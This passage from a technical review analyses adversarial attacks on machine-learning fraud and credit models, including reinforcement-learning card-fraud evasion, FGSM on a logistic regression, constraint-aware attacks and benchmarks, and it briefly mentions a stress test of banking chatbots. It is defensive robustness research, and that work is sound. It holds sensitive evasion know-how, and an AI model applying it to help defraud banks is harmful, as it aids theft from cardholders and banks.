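In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi and colleagues apply reinforcement learning to the case of a fraudster who knows much less, with no training data, no card history and no access to the detector before the first real attempt. In his doctoral thesis, Lunghi (2025) reports that common attacks perform poorly on fraud detection because their designers assumed a different kind of attacker. He also models fraudsters' behaviour using real industrial data and concludes that they know little about the cards they steal.

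In each round, the attacker sees the known features $x_k$ and chooses the controllable ones $x_c$, while the features $x_u$ stay hidden. The detector f returns 0 if it accepts the payment and 1 if it refuses. The attacker tries to maximise the number of accepted payments over a fixed number of rounds:

$$\max \sum_{t=1}^{t_{\max}} \left[1 - f(x_c^t, x_k^t, x_u^t)\right]$$

An exploratory payment that the detector refuses lowers the total like any other refusal.

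The attack uses proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that limits how much each update changes the agent's behaviour. A small neural network takes $x_k$ and produces the mean and covariance of a normal distribution, from which the attack draws $x_c$. The attack tries many different payments when this distribution is wide and repeats payments similar to those that worked when it is narrow. Learning the covariance also lets the attack change features together, for example by pairing larger amounts with certain kinds of shop.

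Lunghi and colleagues compared it with simple mimicry attacks, which draw the controllable features from a statistical model of genuine transactions. Mimicry needs a sample of those transactions, which *FRAUD-RLA* does not. On data from a transaction simulator, with all customer and terminal aggregates hidden, the average success rates were:

| Detector | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | All 4,000 | Best mimicry attack |
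|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Neural network | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.33 |

The two detectors were almost equally good on ordinary test data, missing 18% and 19% of frauds. But the attack got nearly everything past the neural network, while against the random forest it did little better than mimicry.

The forest seems to have depended on features that the attacker couldn't change. When the simulated attacker could also set the terminal aggregates, which no ordinary fraudster could do, the average success rate over 4,000 attempts rose from 0.28 to 0.74. Merely knowing the aggregates didn't help, but the simulator generates customers and terminals independently, so one gives no information about the other. Lunghi and colleagues are now studying whether a bank can train a detector to rely more on features that attackers can't see or control.

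The forest also resisted the attack better on other data. In an easy artificial task, where both detectors classified ordinary cases almost perfectly, a quarter of the features were fixed and half were hidden. The attack succeeded about 3% of the time against the forest and 96% against the neural network. On a public set of real card payments with the same split, it succeeded 64% of the time against the forest and 96% against the network. The features in that dataset are mathematical combinations of the original fields, and the researchers chose at random which ones the attacker could set. No payer could set such values directly, so the simulator is the better guide even though its data is artificial.

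### What the success rates leave out

Four thousand attempts is a large number for an attacker with a limited supply of cards, because in the *FRAUD-RLA* formulation a refusal can also block the card. At a success rate of 0.28, the random forest would refuse 2,880 of the 4,000 payments, and the attacker could lose that many cards. The neural network would refuse about 60 of the first 300 payments and only about 10 of the next 700. A criminal group could plausibly obtain 60 cards, so the neural network's result is more worrying than the forest's.

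The attacker also learns immediately and reliably whether each payment succeeded. No investigator later blocks a card over a payment that the detector accepted, and the detector never changes. Lunghi and colleagues list delayed feedback, categorical features and limits on how often a card can be used as problems for future work. The reward is 1 for any accepted payment, regardless of amount, so the attack could score well by learning to make payments of very little value.

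The researchers balanced the classes, so half of the transactions were fraudulent. They note that this doesn't directly affect the attack, but it does affect the detector. On the simulator's data, the random forest caught 82% of frauds, and 95% of its alarms were correct, which implies that it flagged about 4.3% of genuine payments. If only 0.17% of payments were fraudulent, as in the public card data, it would raise about 31 false alarms for every fraud it caught. A bank would have to flag far fewer payments, so it would miss more fraud. In this respect, the test may underestimate how often an attack would succeed.

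*FRAUD-RLA*'s most important simplification is to treat every attempt as a separate problem. After each payment, the attacker receives new known and hidden features, as if starting with a different card at a different terminal. An earlier attempt can change what the attacker does next, but it can't change the next payment's aggregates. Suppose the attacker learns that the detector accepts €75 payments. On the card from the earlier example, which already had €90 of payments that day, five payments of €75 would bring the daily total to €465 and the count to eight. The detector might then refuse a sixth because of the higher total or count, an effect missing from the *FRAUD-RLA* tests.

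### A fully sequential test

A more realistic test would follow each card until the bank blocks it. If $h_t$ is the card's history before payment $a_t$, the attacker's aim for one card would be

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{amount}(a_t)\,\bigl(1-f(a_t, h_t)\bigr)\right] - \text{cost of the card}$$

where π is the attacker's strategy and T is the last attempt before the block. After each payment, the simulator would add it to the history, along with anything the cardholder had bought in the meantime, and recalculate the aggregates. The detector could block the card at once, or an investigator could do so several payments later. The bank would also retrain the model during the test, using labels that arrive late.

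Mead and colleagues' model includes the changing history and the blocked card, but it has only three inputs and its verdicts are immediate. *FRAUD-RLA* has a more realistic detector and hidden features, but no history that the attacker's payments can change. A 2026 test of banking chatbots, *Stress-Testing Policy-Grounded Banking Agents Against Adaptive Fraud*, simulates a caller who changes tactics during a conversation, but its target is a language model that handles customers' requests, not a detector that scores payments.

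A sequential test could produce higher or lower success rates. Repeated payments would push up the daily totals, and late blocks would make it harder to learn which payments triggered them. But an attacker who could plan ahead might use early payments to make later ones look ordinary, a strategy that *FRAUD-RLA*'s training does not reward. The 0.97 success rate against the neural network is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a real attacker could achieve.

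Lunghi and colleagues warn in the survey that a bank that underestimates adaptive fraudsters will have too little protection when one finds a successful method. If the bank overestimates them, it will give up accuracy for robustness it doesn't need, and will block more genuine customers or miss more ordinary fraud every day. To weigh these risks, the bank needs to know how much money an attacker can take per card and how many cards the attacker loses while learning, neither of which can be worked out from a success rate averaged over thousands of unrelated payments.

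## When image attacks do succeed on financial data, and how to test robustness

Image attacks sometimes work on financial data almost unchanged. *Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used FGSM against a card-fraud detector and cut its recall, the share of frauds it catches, from 92% to 56%.

### FGSM against a card-fraud detector

The detector was a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and converts it into a probability. The data came from a widely used dataset on the website Kaggle, with 284,807 payments that European cardholders made over two days in 2013, of which only 492 were fraudulent. Each payment has 30 columns: the time, the amount, and 28 others labelled V1 to V28, whose meaning the publishers have hidden.

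Fok and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the model's weights. With ε = 2.2, FGSM moved all 30 columns of each fraud by 2.2. These are some of the values for one fraud that the detector then accepted:

| Column | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 48,884.0 | 48,886.2 |
| Amount | 19.73 | 17.53 |
| V1 | −2.14 | −4.34 |
| V17 | −7.14 | −4.94 |
| V28 | −0.15 | −2.35 |

The attack moved every column by the same amount, 2.2, which is a tiny change to a value of 48,884 but a large one to a value of −0.15. Because the time and the amount hardly changed, Fok and colleagues conclude that the attack targets the abstract columns instead of the raw transaction details. The columns' different scales can explain the same pattern.

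The study doesn't mention checking whether the altered payments were valid, or even whether any amounts had become negative. In a logistic regression, the gradient for a given column has the same sign for every fraud. The attack therefore lowers every fraud's amount by 2.20, so a fraud of 1.00 becomes a payment of −1.20 unless the software clips the result.

Raising ε above 2.2 had no further effect, which is odd for this kind of model. If w holds the weights and b is a constant, FGSM changes the weighted sum to

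$$w^\top x + b - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

so a large enough ε should get every fraud accepted. Fok and colleagues suggest that larger changes may push the payments too far from their original distribution, but distance alone can't stop a weighted sum from falling. Rounding is a more likely cause. When the model is almost certain that a payment is fraudulent, the software may store the probability as exactly 1. The gradient is then zero, and FGSM leaves the payment unchanged. If this happened, the attack never altered the frauds that the detector was surest about, and a better attack would have pushed recall below 56%.

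Fok and colleagues then gave 36 successful examples to a random forest trained on the same dataset, which classified 34 (94%) as legitimate. That rate excludes the frauds on which FGSM had already failed. A fifth of the dataset contains about 98 frauds, and the logistic regression originally caught about 90 of them, so roughly 38% of the attacked frauds got past both models. The study also lacks a comparison with random changes of the same size. A forest may classify almost any row as legitimate if it no longer resembles the frauds in the training data, whether or not the changes were computed from a gradient. In the insider test by Carminati and colleagues, at most 16.1% of the examples got past a random forest.

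### Columns without meaning

V1 to V28 are principal components, which are weighted sums of the original fields. The first captures as much of the variation in the data as one weighted sum can, the second as much as possible of what remains, and so on. The publishers used them to protect confidentiality. Without the original fields and the weights, nobody can tell what a change in V1 means for a payment.

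Suppose the original data had only two fields, the sum s spent today and the number n of payments today, both standardised. Their principal components could be

$$V_1 = \frac{s+n}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad V_2 = \frac{s-n}{\sqrt{2}}$$

An attack that raises V1 by 2.2 and lowers V2 by 2.2 leaves spending (s) unchanged and raises the number of payments (n) by 3.11 standard deviations. If one standard deviation is two payments, the altered record has 6.22 extra payments and no extra spending, which is impossible. A tester who has only V1 and V2 sees two ordinary decimal numbers, and can't distinguish this change from others of the same size that might correspond to a real payment.

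Zeng and colleagues use the Kaggle data as a control for this reason. All of the altered records pass the study's validity check because there are no rules to break. Their main attack, limited to 0.1 standard deviations per column, changed no decisions on this dataset. This is weak evidence of robustness because each run used a small sample with only about ten frauds. Tests on this dataset can show that a model's output is sensitive to its inputs, but not whether a fraudster could exploit that sensitivity.

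### Attacks on credit and company accounts

The attack in *Black-Box Adversarial Entry in Finance through Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2021), by Agarwal and Ratha, uses simple arithmetic instead of gradients, though it is sometimes grouped with the image attacks. In their systematic review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues describe it as flipping yes-or-no fields and changing numeric fields by a constant or through logarithms and exponentials. These changes don't depend on the model, so an attacker can try them on any classifier. Agarwal and Ratha tested several traditional classifiers to see which withstand small changes, and altered columns one at a time to see which cause the most errors.

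Despite the study's title, the two datasets the review lists for it are about credit risk. One covers credit approval and has 14 fields, and the other covers defaults and has 23. Dyrmishi and colleagues count the study among those that consider whether altered records are feasible, but not among those that test transfer between models. Flipping a yes-or-no field leaves a valid value, but adding a constant to a number can contradict another field. Agarwal and Ratha themselves mention strong dependencies between fields as a reason financial data are harder to attack than images.

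Evasion is more plausible where the attacker writes much of the record. A company prepares its own accounts, so it has far more freedom to alter the record than a thief with a stolen card. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack* (Raff, Kukla and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a company could overstate its earnings without raising suspicion, in a scenario that lawyers and accountants helped to make realistic. In about half of the cases, a company could inflate its earnings by 100% to 200% while lowering its fraud score by 15%. The lower score matters only if it takes the company below the level that triggers an investigation.

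### How a test can overstate or understate the danger

Zeng and colleagues kept the attack, the neural network and the limit on changes fixed, and varied only how they enforced the rules. The table shows the results on the LCLD loans. PR-AUC summarises precision and recall across all decision thresholds, and a perfect model scores 1. The last column counts valid records on which the attack changed the model's decision.

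| Treatment of the rules | PR-AUC | Valid successes |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.308 | none |
| Ignore the rules | 0.105 | 3.7 |
| Ignore them, then discard invalid records | 0.306 | 3.7 |
| Repair the record after every step | 0.105 | 2,071.0 |
| Repair it and freeze fields the borrower can't change | 0.105 | 2,832.3 |

About 99.9% of the unconstrained attack's successes are impossible loans, so the attack exaggerates how vulnerable the model is. Discarding those loans makes the model look almost completely robust, which is also misleading, because an attack constrained to valid loans from the start finds more than 700 times as many valid examples as the filtered attack.

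On Sparkov, a dataset of simulated card payments, an unconstrained attack lowered PR-AUC from 0.626 to 0.005 without producing a single valid success. Keeping the categories valid during the attack gave 17 valid successes and a PR-AUC of 0.440. The unconstrained result therefore greatly overstated the damage, while filtering out the invalid examples left PR-AUC at 0.626 and showed no damage at all.

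The counts include changes in either direction, so some successes may be good loans that the model began to refuse. They also depend on the attack. Let $V_{\text{valid}}$ be the number of test records for which some valid change within the limit would fool the model. Let $V_{\text{found}}$ be the number for which a rule-following attack finds such a change, and let $V_{\text{any}}$ be the number for which any change at all would work, valid or not. Then

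$$V_{\text{found}} \le V_{\text{valid}} \le V_{\text{any}}$$

A constrained attack can miss valid evasions, so its success rate is only a lower bound on the model's vulnerability, and a stronger attack may raise that bound. An upper bound requires a search that can't miss a valid evasion, such as the exact solver that Kantchelian and colleagues built for trees. Unconstrained FGSM gives neither bound because it counts impossible records as successes and misses some possible ones.

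Whether a test counts records that break the data's rules can change which model looks best. Zeng and colleagues ran Square Attack on three models trained on the IEEE-CIS payment data. When invalid records counted, the neural network had the highest PR-AUC (0.109) and XGBoost the lowest (0.037). After invalid records were filtered out, XGBoost had the highest (0.548) and the neural network the lowest (0.432).

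The filtered ranking probably reflects ordinary accuracy more than robustness. In the main attack on IEEE-CIS, no altered record passed the filter, yet the filtered PR-AUC was 0.433, the same as with no attack, apparently because the software put the original records back. Zeng and colleagues did not run Square Attack with the rules enforced at every step, so neither ranking shows which model best resists valid attacks.

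Under the strictest version of the main attack, adversarial training raised the neural network's PR-AUC from 0.105 to 0.316 on LCLD, from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.501 to 0.577 on Sparkov. Another defence, tested against the same attack, cut off numeric input values more than three standard deviations from the mean. It had no effect on LCLD and made the results worse on the two payment datasets. An attack that moves values by at most 0.1 standard deviations rarely pushes them past this limit, but a real fraud may stand out because of an extreme value.

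### What most studies leave out

Dyrmishi and colleagues searched four academic databases in early 2025, followed citations, and selected 53 studies that introduce or apply attacks on tabular models. The studies contain 61 attacks. Five of the 53 focus on finance.

| What the study considers | Studies out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Success of the attack | 53 |
| Feasibility in any form | 44 |
| Permitted values and types | 38 |
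| Fields the attacker can't change | 33 |
| Relations between fields | 28 |
| All three kinds of constraint | 13 |
| Models with a defence | 19 |
| Transfer to another model | 15 |

Even 28 overstates how many studies reliably enforce relations. Only 19 of them do so explicitly, for instance by repairing records or using a solver. Thirteen, including some of those 19, rely on indirect methods, usually a generative model trained to imitate real records. The review cites evidence that up to 99% of the records such models generate can break the rules.

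The review also contains good evidence that image methods can be adapted. Of the 19 gradient-based attacks, 13 are modified image attacks, typically with an added repair step or a penalty for broken rules. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that small changes to existing attacks may be enough in many situations.

That conclusion applies to attackers who can edit a table row. The review excluded attacks made before software turns the raw data into table features, and a card fraudster has to act at that stage. It also excluded studies that only measure robustness with established attacks.

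### TabularBench and its successors

Studies that use different data, rules and attacks are hard to compare, so *TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) introduced a public benchmark. It applies CAA, the combined gradient and search attack described earlier, to more than 200 models and discards any altered record that breaks a rule. The models include versions trained with seven defences inspired by computer vision, with and without hundreds of thousands of extra synthetic records.

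The benchmark covers five tasks in finance, healthcare and security. The financial task uses the LCLD loans, and the others involve phishing links, intensive-care patients, botnet traffic and malware, so none uses payment data. The benchmark by Zeng and colleagues adds three payment datasets and includes tree models, but it treats every dataset as a static table and splits records into training and test sets at random instead of by date. It therefore can't measure how well an attack works under concept drift.

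Researchers have also used three of the TabularBench datasets to test tabular foundation models, which are transformers trained in advance on large amounts of synthetic tables. A bank gives such a model up to 10,000 labelled records, called the context, along with the row to classify, instead of training it on the bank's data. The bank can change the model's predictions by changing the context.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* reports that robust accuracy on LCLD under CAA was 8.5% for the foundation model TabPFNv2 and 10.2% for TabICL, and compares these results with 52.6% for STG, the most robust specialised model. But STG is an exception among the five specialised networks in the earlier results on the same data. The other four scored between 0% and 7.9%, so the foundation models seem about as vulnerable as most specialised networks.

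The attacks assumed full access to the model and its context, which a fraudster wouldn't normally have. A more practical concern is that an attacker can use a foundation model as a surrogate. This requires no training and relatively few labelled records, though the records must be similar to the bank's. Adversarial examples made with the surrogate transferred to random forests and XGBoost, but less well to neural networks.

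The proposed defence changes the context and leaves the model's parameters θ alone. If C is the context and h is the model, it looks for

$$\min_{C} \; \max_{\delta} \; L\bigl(h(x+\delta \mid C, \theta),\, y\bigr)$$

where δ is a permitted perturbation. In practice, the method gradually replaces records in the context with adversarial versions. On LCLD, this raised robust accuracy from 9.9% to 41.2%, and it worked better than adversarial training of the model's parameters. An adversarially trained STG did much better still, at 81.5%.

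These gains should be checked against accuracy on the other loans, because robust accuracy here covers only high-risk loans, and a model that labelled every loan high-risk would score 100%. In the earlier tests, STG identified only 66.4% of high-risk loans with no attack. Its score of 81.5% under attack suggests that adversarial training also made it more likely to label a loan high-risk, so some of the improvement may come from wrongly flagging more good borrowers. The same could be true of the improved context.

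### What a test of a transaction model has to state

In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi and colleagues write that research lacks proper assessments of the risk from fraudsters who adapt. A bank can't judge that risk from a success rate unless it knows what the simulated fraudster was able to do. For a stolen-card test, a complete description might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Controllable fields | the attacker chooses the amount, time and merchant |
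| Enforced rules | amounts are positive, categories exist, and the simulator recalculates all counts and totals |
| Knowledge of history | the attacker knows the payments already attempted, but not the cardholder's purchases |
| Number of attempts | up to five payments on each of 50 cards |
| Feedback | the attacker learns at once whether a payment is accepted; later blocks come without a reason |
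| Gain | money taken, minus the cost of the cards |

The controllable fields should be fields of the raw transaction, because the attacker can change aggregated features only through payments.

Testers should publish the rules that define a valid record and the share of altered records that satisfy them. Zeng and colleagues recommend reporting that share along with PR-AUC with and without the attack, and the number and share of successful alterations that are valid. Running the test on unaltered records and on records with random changes of the same size also helps separate the attack's effect from the model's ordinary errors.

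A description of the attacker's knowledge should cover the training data for any surrogate model as well as the card's history. Yu and Wang (2023) propose testing card-fraud models with a surrogate built by semi-supervised learning, which combines labelled and unlabelled records. This seems a reasonable choice when the attacker has many transaction records but fraud labels for only a few.

The number of attempts should include every submission to the target, even those the attacker uses only to learn. Queries to a surrogate belong in a separate total because they don't put a card at risk. Of the 53 studies in the review, 18 consider efficiency, and most of those measure it in running time, but an attack that takes an hour and submits one payment is more dangerous to a bank than one that submits a thousand payments in a second.

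Testers should also specify whether the attacker sees a score or only a decision, how long that feedback takes to arrive, and whether the model changes in the meantime.

Few studies measure the attacker's gain. Dyrmishi and colleagues single out one credit-scoring study for measuring success by the money a bank loses, though the profits that Kireev and colleagues calculate seem to qualify too. An evasion rate alone doesn't show whether an attack is profitable. If a stolen card costs €50 and stops working at the first refusal, and the bank accepts 60 of 100 attempted payments, the 40 refusals cost the fraudster €2,000 in cards. With payments of €20, the fraudster takes €1,200 and loses €800 overall. If each payment is €150, the fraudster takes €9,000 and makes a profit of €7,000 at the same 60% evasion rate.
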